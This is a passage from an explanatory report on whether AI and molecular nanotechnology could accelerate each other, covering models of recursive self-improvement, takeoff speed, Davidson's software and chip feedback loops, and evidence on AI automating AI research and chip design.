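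A success rate of 19% is very good if a team can test each part separately. Fifteen designs for each part give a 95% chance that at least one works, so a machine with ten parts would need about 150 tests, which a laboratory could run in one round. If the team could test only the complete machine, with one untested design for each part, it would succeed about once in 16 million attempts. An AI would therefore try to divide its machine into parts it could test separately. That becomes difficult when the parts press on and heat one another or bend out of shape together, as Richard Jones expects them to in Drexler's machines.

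Sticking to a target is also much easier for a protein than doing mechanical work. In 2022 Baker's group designed proteins that assemble into an axle inside a ring. The parts can rotate relative to each other, but only through random jostling, which moves them in both directions. In 2025 the group reported designed enzymes that perform a reaction with several steps. The best was about as efficient as a typical natural enzyme, although the group tested it on a molecule that is easy to split. These are important advances, but they are still a long way from a protein machine that builds something out of ceramic or diamond.

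Automated laboratories can run more experiments with less waiting. In 2023 a robotic laboratory at Berkeley called the A-Lab reported making 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the data and argued that the A-Lab had probably discovered no new materials, partly because it had mistaken known compounds for new ones. The robots had mixed and heated the powders successfully, but the software that interpreted the results was unreliable. An AI working on nanotechnology would also need a reliable way to identify what it had made.

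A better result came in February 2026, when OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to lower the cost of making proteins outside living cells. The model designed a batch of experiments, received the results and designed the next batch. It tested more than 36,000 mixtures in only six rounds and cut the production cost by 40%, which shows how well parallel testing can work. But the AI was adjusting a recipe that already worked, using standard equipment that could measure every result, and nobody has shown the same speed on a process that has never worked.

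Drexler thinks AI has removed the obstacle that held up the protein route for forty years. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he expects design to remain the bottleneck and AI to determine how fast it clears. But he also says the chain of developments "remains long", running from systems of proteins through several more generations of materials and devices. This could happen over years but would be hard to complete in a week, especially since nobody has yet gone from soft protein machinery to stiff machinery.

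### Whether nanotechnology would bring AI

Omohundro also expected nanotechnology to bring AI within a few years, because almost any task in AI becomes easy with unlimited computing power. A program could recognise what is in a photograph, for instance, by trying every possible scene in a graphics program until one produced the same picture.

Nanocomputers would not be powerful enough to check every possible version of a scene by brute force. A scene that takes 100 bits to describe, about as much information as a dozen letters of text, has roughly 10^30 versions. Drexler's rod processors could execute about 1.7 × 10^19 instructions a second on a kilowatt of power. Even if drawing and checking each version took only one instruction, the search would last more than 2,000 years. Brute force would have to be combined with a method that narrows the search, and much of AI research consists of finding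 such methods.

Omohundro also suggested copying the human brain, which requires a detailed scan as well as a computer. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky agreed that nanotechnology would be the most likely way to get such a scan. But he thought that people who could scan a brain that well would already have more than enough computing power, and probably enough brain science, to build an AI by an easier method.

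The easier method turned out to be training neural networks on large amounts of data, and cheap nanocomputers would help with that. California's law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A kilowatt of rod processors could do that much arithmetic in about ten weeks, if someone found a way to supply them with memory. A small company could then afford a training run that now takes a very large data centre. The company would still need training data and good methods, both of which exist today because AI developed before molecular nanotechnology.

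In a series on the singularity for the magazine *GOOD*, Anissimov and Mijic suggested that smarter-than-human intelligence might be the most direct way to get nanofactories. Progress since then fits their suggestion fairly well. AI has transformed protein design, while nanotechnology has produced no molecular computers for AI.

### Which should come first

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that if superintelligence and advanced nanotechnology are both coming, superintelligence should come first. A safe superintelligence could help people handle nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safe. If nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive its dangers without that help and then face the dangers of superintelligence as well.

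GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* concludes that the technology would probably make it much easier to develop new weapons and to produce them cheaply in large numbers with only a small industrial base.

Bostrom developed the argument in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), which distinguishes two kinds of risk. A state risk lasts as long as the world stays in a certain condition, so the danger adds up over time, as with asteroid impacts. A step risk comes from going through a transition, and waiting doesn't by itself increase it. A world with nanotechnology but no superintelligence might face a state risk of war for decades. Creating a superintelligence is mainly a step risk, which people have to take once whichever technology comes first.

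A small calculation shows what the argument depends on. Let *a* be the chance that superintelligence causes a catastrophe if it comes first, *n* the chance that nanotechnology does so if it comes first, and *a′* the chance that superintelligence causes one after people have survived nanotechnology. If a safe superintelligence would remove the danger from nanotechnology completely, the chances of surviving both are:

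- superintelligence first: 1 − *a*
- nanotechnology first: (1 − *n*)(1 − *a′*)

Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is 30% and *n* is 10%. Developing superintelligence first gives a 70% chance of survival. Developing nanotechnology first is better only if it lowers the later risk from superintelligence to below about 22%.

Bostrom acknowledges that if superintelligence came later, researchers would have longer to work out how to control it, and society might learn something useful from managing another dangerous technology first. A critic who thinks researchers are far from ready, and would use the extra years well, could reasonably prefer nanotechnology to come first.

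But nanotechnology might not provide much extra time, because computers made with it would make AI easier to build. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky counted this as a strong reason to want AI first. He argued that more computing power reduces the skill needed to create a powerful AI but not the skill needed to make it safe. He joked about a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. If he is right, *a′* could be higher than *a*, and putting nanotechnology first would be worse on both counts.

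A different objection is that nobody can choose the order. Yudkowsky himself wrote that people can realistically speed up or slow down technologies only by a limited amount. AI now has a very large lead over nanotechnology. If Omohundro is right that the second technology would follow within a few years, the order would make little difference to how long people had to prepare.

Bostrom also treats the arrival of AI as a single event, but AI systems have been improving gradually. Programs like RFdiffusion already speed up molecular engineering, though they are far from superintelligent. Such tools could lead to advanced nanotechnology before anyone builds a superintelligence that could help to control it. AI would then have come first without providing the protection against nanotechnology's dangers that Bostrom wanted.

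## The mathematics of a loop that speeds itself up

Premise 5 is that better AI would improve hardware, better hardware would improve AI, and each round would take less time than the one before. In the simplest version, computing power becomes infinite after four years. The arithmetic is correct, but computing power becomes infinite only if the rounds can keep getting shorter without limit. If every round takes at least some minimum time, computing power could still grow extremely fast, but it would stay finite, and the early rounds would take up most of the wait.

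### Infinity in four years

Solomonoff worked out an early mathematical version of this loop in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). The price of a given amount of computing was then halving about every four years. He reasoned that once artificial computer scientists matched the human ones in total ability, research would go twice as fast and the price would halve every two years. The same money would then buy more artificial researchers, who would speed up research again.

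His model has two equations:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = ac

Here c is the size of the research community, counting people and machines, and x is the amount of computing a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the yearly spending on artificial researchers, and the constant a is set so that a community of size 1 halves the price of computing every four years. The first equation means that the community grows faster when computing is cheap, and the second that computing gets cheaper faster when the community is large.

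For any spending above zero, c reaches infinity at a finite date. If the first year's spending buys machines equal to a tenth of the human community, this takes about 11 years. It takes about four and a half years with ten times as much spending, and about 21 with a tenth as much.

Most of the growth comes very late. In the 11-year case, the community takes just over five years to double, reaches ten times its original size with a little more than a year left, and reaches a hundred times with about six weeks left. Solomonoff predicted only a hundredfold increase, not an infinite one. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped working. He thought the weakest assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper, because that had required completely new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He had only "a faith based on performance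 of the past" in technologies nobody had discovered yet.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, reduces the argument to one line. It is the series that Yudkowsky used in 1996 to predict a singularity in about 2025, in which AIs do the research on chips and each doubling of chip speed halves the time to the next. The only difference is that the first doubling takes two years instead of eighteen months:

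2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

The sum never passes four because each new term covers only half of the remaining distance.

Yudkowsky had also posted a version with two-year doublings, which he called "recursive Moore's Law". Robin Hanson objected in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* (1996) that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky had not shown that a doubling takes a fixed amount of the researchers' own time. In the same thread, Eugene Leitl (1996) argued that progress was already levelling off. He thought chipmakers would eventually reach the limits of patterning silicon with light. In his view, the loop could then stall for years while they waited for nanotechnology, which was meant to speed it up.

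Two years later, in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, Yudkowsky (1998) accepted that the scenario was not a plausible forecast. He had meant it to illustrate feedback, and he agreed that nothing justified assuming the eighteen-month doublings would continue forever. The scenario also left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and minds that are better instead of merely faster. He thought these omissions made it too pessimistic, and he called it a "least-case argument". The scenario does show that human rates of progress are a poor guide once machines do the research, but it can't set a minimum speed for that progress, because it assumes endless doublings and they might not continue.

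### Using faster chips and running on them

Chip engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades without an explosion. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky (2008) explains that the speed of their computers was not what held them back. He guesses that if Intel's engineers had to work with computers ten years out of date, the next doubling would take perhaps nineteen months instead of eighteen. With computers from ten years in the future, it might take seventeen.

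Yudkowsky had never worked at Intel, and a reader objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on a computer from 1998. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would connect many old computers. Chip design may need a minimum amount of computing power, as the reader suggested, but that doesn't mean extra power would speed it up much.

Yudkowsky compares a weak loop to someone who buys one bond and spends the interest. Their income rises once and then stays level, whereas someone who reinvests the interest gets compound growth. A program that speeds up other programs can also be run on itself, but this is more like buying one bond. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) suggests that such a program might become 20% faster on the first pass and 3% faster on the second, and soon stop improving, for a total gain of only about 24%.

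The loop becomes much stronger if the researchers are themselves software running on the chips they improve. Let y be the time the researchers have experienced. If chip speed grows exponentially with y, and y passes faster on faster chips, then

dy/dt = e^y

and y reaches infinity at a finite date. The roboticist Hans Moravec had described the same feedback in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). If someone gave these researchers chips six doublings ahead of their own, they would immediately work 64 times as fast, while the human engineers at Intel would hardly notice a difference.

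Yudkowsky said this scenario was not "the tiniest bit realistic". He had to assume that robots, sensors, factories and the whole economy paying for them speed up along with the chips. So the halving series already depends on premise 3.

Under his assumptions, even a long pause in chip progress would not matter much. He imagined chips stagnating for ten years of research time before a breakthrough. For researchers running 64 times as fast, that would take 57 days. Leitl's wait for nanotechnology might shrink similarly, but only if the experiments also ran 64 times as fast.

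### The growth equation

Economists and AI researchers often describe feedback like this with a single equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is some measure of the AI's capability, k is a constant, and r measures how strongly present capability affects further progress. If r is 0, A grows in a straight line. If r is 1, A grows exponentially, like money at a fixed rate of interest. If r is above 1, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, which is super-exponential growth. In this equation, super-exponential growth always leads to what Ord calls singular growth, where A reaches infinity at a finite date.

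Doubling times make the effect of r easier to see. Each time A doubles, the next doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the last one. If the first takes two years:

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for 20 doublings | Reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Twice as long | About 2 million years | Never |
| 0.5 | 41% longer | About 4,900 years | Never |
| 0.9 | 7% longer | 84 years | Never |
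| 1 | The same | 40 years | Never |
| 1.1 | 7% shorter | 22 years | After 30 years |
| 1.5 | 29% shorter | 6.8 years | After 6.8 years |
| 2 | Half as long | 4 years | After 4 years |

The halving series is the case where r is 2. Moravec (2003) points out in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that any r even slightly above 1 gives an infinity, which moves further into the future as r gets closer to 1.

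Twenty doublings are a factor of about a million, roughly the improvement that Davidson and colleagues thought chips might achieve before reaching Landauer's limit. If growth has to end there anyway, r = 1 divides stagnation from explosion less sharply than it seems to. Raising r from 0.9 to 1.1 greatly shortens the time for those doublings, from 84 years to 22, but growth reaches the limit in both cases.

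Diminishing returns lower r. Ord explains this with a model by the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The positive number β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find as people use up the easy ones. With a fixed number of human researchers, r is 1 − β, so growth is always slower than exponential.

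AI researchers change this because their number depends on how efficient AI software is. If A is that efficiency and C is the computing power the software runs on, the amount of AI labour is C times A. With C fixed, r becomes 1 + λ − β, and growth is singular if λ is larger than β. If, for illustration, λ is 0.6 and β is 0.9, then r is 0.7 and the percentage growth rate of A keeps falling.

But under the joint hypothesis, C would grow too. If better AI raised computing power in proportion to A, r would be 1 + 2λ − β, which is 1.3 with the same numbers. A software loop that would fade out on its own could therefore run away when joined to a hardware loop. This is the best mathematical support for premise 5. Its weakness is that C responds instantly in the equation, whereas new chips take time to make. The values of λ and β also have to come from measurements.

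Ord adds that this model describes growth in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. An AI could also use its research to become smarter, so the model may underestimate what would happen.

### Faster than exponential without reaching infinity

Kurzweil knew that any r above 1 gives an infinity, and he didn't believe in one. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book, he wrote that infinite knowledge was hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. He preferred to add a logarithm:

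dA/dt = A + A log A

Kurzweil justified this by comparing knowledge to a network. If the internet doubles in size, it becomes more useful to each user but not twice as useful. He assumed that the value to each user is proportional to the logarithm of the number of users, A, so the value of the whole network is proportional to A log A. Ord gives a similar reason for research, where each researcher might benefit a little from having more colleagues.

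With this equation, each doubling takes less time than the last, but growth never becomes fast enough to reach infinity in a finite time. If the first doubling takes 2 years, the next three take about 1.3, 0.97 and 0.77 years. The first twenty take about 10 years in total, and the first hundred take about 16. This is called double-exponential growth because the exponent grows exponentially.

Kurzweil's equation is very close to the border between growth that reaches infinity in finite time and growth that doesn't. Moravec found that squaring the logarithm in it is enough to make it reach infinity in finite time again. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell these equations apart. Ord at first considered growth to infinity in finite time a narrow special case, since even slightly diminishing returns could prevent it. He changed his mind when he considered that each pass through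 a feedback loop takes time.

### Why the length of a cycle matters

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, as though an AI benefited from each discovery immediately. Real improvement comes in steps, because a new model or chip has to be finished before anyone can use it for the next round. Ord compares this to the howl of feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to get back to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps of that length. In AI development, the steps can last months or years.

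The generation time is the time a feedback loop takes to complete one cycle. If it never changes, A can't reach infinity in a finite time, however much each cycle adds, because only a finite number of cycles fit into any finite period and each makes a finite improvement.

The doubling time differs from the generation time because it also depends on how much each cycle achieves. Suppose every cycle takes a year, and successive cycles multiply A by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The doubling time falls from 12 months to 6, then 3, then 1.5, as in the halving series. If the pattern continues, A would be about two billion times its original size after five years, and it would still be finite after fifty.

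Ord then lets the generation time vary and proves a theorem. A reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, two conditions are true:

- The generation times of all the cycles add up to a finite total.
- The improvements from all the cycles add up to an infinite total.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many cycles finish before any given date, so A is still finite then. If they add up to a finite total, infinitely many cycles finish within that time, and A passes every level as long as the improvements don't also have a finite sum.

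The halving series meets both conditions, because its generation times add up to four years and every cycle doubles A. But A would still reach infinity in four years if each cycle added only one unit, or even shrinking amounts such as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, whose sum has no limit. Singular growth therefore depends much more on how quickly the cycles shorten than on how much each one increases A.

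The cycles also have to shorten fast enough. If the first takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on, the total time grows without limit, so A never becomes infinite. If the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 years instead, the total is about 101 years, although nobody could tell the two patterns apart over the first few cycles.

An observer therefore can't confirm that growth is heading for infinity by watching it speed up. Ord gives an example in which the monthly growth rate is 10%, then 20%, then 30%. Someone who trusted the standard equation would conclude that r is above 1 and that growth is heading for infinity. But if the pattern continued, A would grow as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is super-exponential but always finite. He suggests that regulators might require AI companies to report their generation times as well as their models' abilities.

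### What A measures

Whether growth looks exponential can depend on the scale used to measure it. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) questioned the idea of an intelligence explosion because the ratings of chess programs had risen in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, even though computing power and algorithms had improved exponentially. Ord replies that chess ratings are logarithmic. Every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning.

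Switching between a quantity and its logarithm can't create or remove an infinity, because if one grows without limit, so does the other. But some measures can become infinite without anything remarkable happening. For example, when a machine's reliability rises to 100%, its average time between failures becomes infinite.

Chip performance is easier to measure than intelligence, since engineers can count operations per second or per joule. But Hanson's objection that computing power isn't intelligence still applies. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software using it, and Ord doubts that even an unlimited amount would make current kinds of AI good at everything. They learn best when a computer can check their answers, and might stop improving at tasks where it can't.

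### A floor and a ceiling

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could become arbitrarily short. An AI might rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but that changes only a small part of what makes it capable, so the gains would soon run out. Improving the main training run of a model takes months, and developing a new way to pattern chips can take decades. AI could shorten all of these times, but each would probably still have some minimum.

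If the generation time falls to a floor and stays there, growth then depends on how much each cycle adds. Adding a fixed amount per cycle gives linear growth, while adding a fixed percentage gives exponential growth, which Ord considers quite plausible. If the percentage kept rising, growth could remain super-exponential, but it could not become infinite.

Ord thinks an explosion might go through several phases. Human researchers first produce ordinary exponential growth. As AI takes over their work, the generation time falls and growth becomes super-exponential. Once the generation time reaches the floor, growth is exponential again but much faster than before. Finally, A approaches a ceiling and levels off.

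The ceiling could be lower than the highest intelligence physics allows. An explosion could end earlier because silicon chips can't improve any further, or because the AI lacks data about some subjects. Molecular manufacturing could raise the ceiling as well as lower the floor, if it made computers more powerful than any made of silicon.

Growth can be hard to manage without being singular or even super-exponential. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, every year would bring a decade of progress.

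### Twenty doublings of chip performance

A simple example, calculated for this report from round numbers and not meant as a forecast, shows how much the floor matters. Each cycle doubles chip performance. The first cycle takes 24 months, and each later one takes half as long as the one before until cycle time reaches the floor. The ceiling is 20 doublings, a factor of about a million.

| Shortest possible cycle | Time to reach the ceiling |
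|---|---|
| 24 months | 40 years |
| 12 months | 21 years |
| 6 months | 12 years |
| 3 months | 93 months, or 7 years and 9 months |
| 1 month | Just over 5 years |
| 1 day | Just over 4 years |

With a floor of three months, the first four cycles take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, a total of 45 months. The other sixteen take three months each, which adds 48 months. With a floor of one day, the cycles keep halving until the tenth, and the last ten take one day each. Removing the floor would save only nine more days.

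Lowering the floor from three months to one day saves almost four years. Molecular manufacturing would help most by lowering this floor, since a factory that could build and test new processors within a day would replace one that takes months. It would save even more time if the ceiling were higher, because ten extra doublings would take ten days with a one-day floor and two and a half years with a three-month floor.

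But a lower floor does not shorten the early cycles. The first three take 42 months with either floor and improve the chips only eightfold. With the one-day floor, they account for nearly seven-eighths of the total time. Ordinary factories would have to make the chips for these cycles, because molecular manufacturing would not exist yet. Shortening the first cycle would therefore be more useful than perfecting the last ones. If the first cycle took 12 months instead of 24, the whole series with a one-day floor would take about two years.

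The assumption that faster chips shorten every part of the cycle is generous. If they shortened only the design work, and building and testing still took 12 of the original 24 months in every cycle, 20 doublings would take 22 years.

The benefit of molecular manufacturing also depends on when it arrives. Suppose it takes six years, the rough minimum that follows from Amodei's tenfold speed-up and titotal's guess of 60 years. If the doubling time for ordinary factories had reached a floor of three months, they would have completed 13 doublings by then, and molecular manufacturing would finish the remaining seven in a week instead of 21 months. If the floor were 12 months, they would have completed only five, and molecular manufacturing would do the other 15 in less than two months instead of 15 years. So the slower ordinary chip production remains, the more molecular manufacturing could add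 to the loop.

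## Software, chip design and chip production as separate loops

AI now does much of the work of improving AI software and a little of the work of designing chips. By the best published estimate, this is not yet enough to keep progress accelerating by itself. Premise 5, that the hardware and software loops would compound, is plausible but unproven. Splitting the hardware loop into chip design and chip production makes the premise easier to test, because designing a better chip takes much less time than building another chip factory.

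### Three loops and their delays

Davidson and colleagues distinguish three loops. In the software loop, AI improves training methods, data and everything else about AI apart from the chips. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia (which designs chips), TSMC (which makes them) and ASML (which builds the machines that pattern them). In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine the materials and build and run the factories to produce more chips.

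| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | About 50% | About 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Many months to print new chips | About 65% | About 6 |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | About 80% | About 5 |

A factory can start printing a new chip design within weeks. But Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has been doubling about once a year, which suggests that printing as many chips as already exist would take about twelve months. Some parts of each loop are much faster or slower than the table suggests, and Ord gives a range from seconds to decades.

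Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over the loops in the order shown in the table. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies can record their own staff doing it. Much of the knowledge in chipmaking passes from master to apprentice at other companies, which makes it harder to collect as training data. Chip production comes last because it needs good robots, and AI has progressed slowly in robotics.

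### Where the estimates come from

A loop accelerates if doubling the research effort more than doubles the result. If twice the effort makes AI software three times as efficient, for example, the same chips can run three times as much AI research, so the next doubling comes sooner than the last.

For software, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that each doubling of effort yields between 0.8 and 3.5 doublings of efficiency, depending on the type of software. Adjusting for other kinds of AI progress gives a central estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Progress accelerates if the figure is above 1, and Davidson and colleagues put the odds of that at about even.

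For chips, each doubling of research spending has historically produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. Part of that spending went on equipment and experiments, so extra thinking alone would achieve less. Progress will also get harder as chips approach their physical limits. For production, the argument is that doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build, and any improvement in the robots adds to that. Scarce raw materials could reduce the gain.

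The odds rise when the loops work together, to about 75% for software plus chip technology and about 90% for all three. If the loops succeeded or failed independently, the chance that at least one of the first two was strong enough would already be above 82%. Davidson and colleagues must therefore think that if one loop is weak, the other probably is too. They call the odds, which leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles, very rough.

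The figures for room to grow are even less certain. Davidson and colleagues suppose that the first AI to match top human experts takes 10^29 operations to train, while a person learns with about 10^24. Matching human efficiency would save five orders of magnitude. They guess that another seven might be possible, which makes 12, although their summary gives 13. They get six orders of magnitude for chip technology by assuming that chips approach Landauer's limit, and five for production by assuming that the chips run on energy captured on Earth. Capturing all the Sun's energy would add nine more.

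Together, the three loops could raise effective compute on Earth by about 23 orders of magnitude. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so reaching that limit would take about 23 years at the present pace. Software accounts for more than half of the total, which matters for the hypothesis because software is the only part that needs no new hardware.

### Gradual, bumpy or rapid

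Davidson and colleagues describe three scenarios they find fairly plausible. In the gradual one, progress accelerates only when AI has taken over all three loops. Progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024, because of the long delays, and eventually becomes extremely fast. In the bumpy one, software improves rapidly by about three orders of magnitude and then slows down, and the chip loops speed up later. In the rapid one, software improves by six orders of magnitude or more within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in chipmaking so much that progress hardly pauses.

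None of these takes hours or days. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a "fast takeoff" as a jump from human-level AI to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days. Davidson and colleagues think this very unlikely because computing power is limited and a new AI model takes about three months to train. They cite a mathematical model in which takeoff takes months even under very aggressive assumptions. They add that the best language models of early 2025 were arguably human-level by the standards of the older debate about takeoff, yet superintelligence had not followed.

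The argument from the training delay is strong for the start of an explosion but weaker for its end. Davidson and colleagues think effective compute might conceivably double every day at the fastest point. That is about a hundred times the recent pace, so AI would gain in ten days what now takes about three years.

### Where molecular manufacturing would fit

Davidson and colleagues do not discuss molecular manufacturing, but their framework shows what it would change. Today, an AI that invented a better way to pattern chips would have to wait while ASML built new machines and TSMC installed them. Making more chips with existing technology means waiting for new factories filled with the same kinds of machines. A molecular factory that could build both processors and copies of itself would switch to a new processor design by following new instructions, and would expand production by copying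 itself.

The chip design and chip production loops would merge into one, with a delay of perhaps days instead of months and years. The case for acceleration would also be stronger, because it relies on robots building robots, and a factory that copies itself does this almost by definition. The ceiling would rise less, because the factories would still face the limit on energy from Earth. More efficient chips would do more with the same energy, though, and reversible computing might take them past the six orders of magnitude allowed for chip technology.

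This applies only once the first molecular factory exists. Until then, molecular manufacturing belongs to basic materials science, which Davidson and colleagues describe as having some of the longest delays in chip research. They don't expect those delays to slow the whole loop, because AI will automate the quicker parts first and can then work on the slow ones. That is reasonable for ordinary chips, which can improve without new materials, but an AI trying to build a molecular factory would have to do the slow materials research.

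### How much of AI research AI now does

The software loop is the only one with detailed evidence of how far AI has taken over. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of this, using an Epoch AI scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude had reached level 4 for 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August, up from less than 1% in February. At level 4, the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, where AI does large pieces under close direction. About 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

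None of the work had reached level 5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI at that level would find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without human involvement. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to judge work done by AI could mislead.

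AI's larger share of the work has not produced an equal increase in speed. In an August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The work left to people limits the overall speedup, a principle engineers call Amdahl's law. If AI did 26% of a project instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would go only 1.35 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives Anthropic's code-review bottleneck as an example of the law.

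AI systems have improved rapidly on tests of research skill. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, in which an AI receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later their scores were close to the maximum. CORE-Bench does not test the harder skill of choosing which questions are worth researching.

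Most of this evidence comes from a company describing its own product. The testing organisation METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February 2026, which relied partly on a staff survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* warns that such surveys seldom give well-calibrated answers. METR also thought the report had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concludes that existing evidence is too poor to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, because it depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

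### Whether the software loop sustains itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to estimate whether the loop is strong enough. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed the same. Their model follows one trip around the loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to the research effort, and more research produces better algorithms. The loop sustains itself if the product of three numbers is more than 1:

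return to research × research gained per point of capability × points gained from better algorithms > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Past data suggest that making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points, so doubling their efficiency adds about 4.5. The return to research is roughly 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year. The middle number therefore has to be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point of capability has to add at least about 15% to research effort. Doubling efficiency would then roughly double research effort, which would double efficiency again.

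The middle number is the hardest to measure. Engineers at Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. As of early 2025, studies had not clearly shown any gain, and one found that AI slowed programmers down. Claude's score rose by 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency would increase research effort by only about 48%, so AI would speed up progress without making it accelerate by itself.

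Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation, and small changes in the inputs can reverse the answer. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or only 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points. But the 9% is an average. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would be about 19% per point, above the threshold.

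The return to research is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list, but do not use in their calculation, an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. With research effort still tripling, that estimate would lower the threshold to about 7%, and even the average of 9% would exceed it. But research effort may now be growing much faster than that. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that coding AIs' share of its research computing had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effort is growing faster than results, the return is lower and the threshold is higher. The calculation is therefore better evidence that the loop is near the threshold than that it is below it. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger and could sustain itself in the near future.

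A loop that crosses the threshold may also drop back below it. AI tends to help most with tasks that a computer can check, such as speeding up a kernel, a small program that runs a basic operation on a chip. If a kernel already runs at half the chip's top speed, it can become at most twice as fast. Progress would then come in spurts. AI could become much better at improving its own algorithms without improving as much at everything else, because skills such as judgement may depend on data that better algorithms can't replace.

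The model links AI to hardware only through money. More capable AI brings in more income, which its owners can spend on chips. Cunningham and colleagues say this is obviously happening already at individual companies. Software progress can therefore increase computing power before AI has designed any chips. But the paper leaves a separate hardware research sector to future work, so its result doesn't show whether all three loops would accelerate together.

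### AI that helps to design chips

The best-known attempt to close the chip technology loop is AlphaChip, a Google system that arranges the blocks of circuitry on a chip. Google researchers reported in *Nature* in 2021 that in under six hours it could produce layouts at least as good as those that took human engineers months. It learns by trial and error, scoring higher for layouts with shorter wires and less crowding.

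Other chip designers disputed the result. In 2023 a group led by Andrew Kahng at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the method and found that commercial software and an older technique called simulated annealing generally did as well or better. Google's researchers replied that the group had used much less computing power and had not first trained the system on other chips, which was central to the method. *Nature* attached a warning to the paper in 2023 and removed the warning in 2024 after an investigation. Google says it has used AlphaChip in several generations of its AI chips, and that in one of them the system made the wires about 6% shorter than human experts did. Google's continued use of AlphaChip is good evidence that it works but doesn't settle whether it beats the best alternatives.

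Nvidia has used a similar method on smaller pieces of circuitry. In 2022 its researchers reported that an AI had designed circuits for adding numbers that were up to 25% smaller than those from standard design software, and that the H100 chip contained nearly 13,000 copies of AI-designed circuits.

Google's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, works on both software and chip design. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores them, and the system builds on the best ones. AlphaEvolve made one important kernel 23% faster, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. Gemini is also the language model inside AlphaEvolve, so this is a case of AI speeding up its own training, though 1% of a three-month training run is less than a day. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule work in Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7% of the company's computing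 power, and it removed unnecessary parts from a circuit in a planned AI chip.

Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who led the work on AlphaChip, founded Ricursive Intelligence in 2025 to have AI design the chips that AI runs on. Investors valued it at $4 billion within months, which shows strong commercial interest in the loop. But the measured gains so far range from a few per cent to 25%, each on one part of a chip. Acceleration would require AI to repeatedly improve whole chips by large factors.

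### Factories and robots

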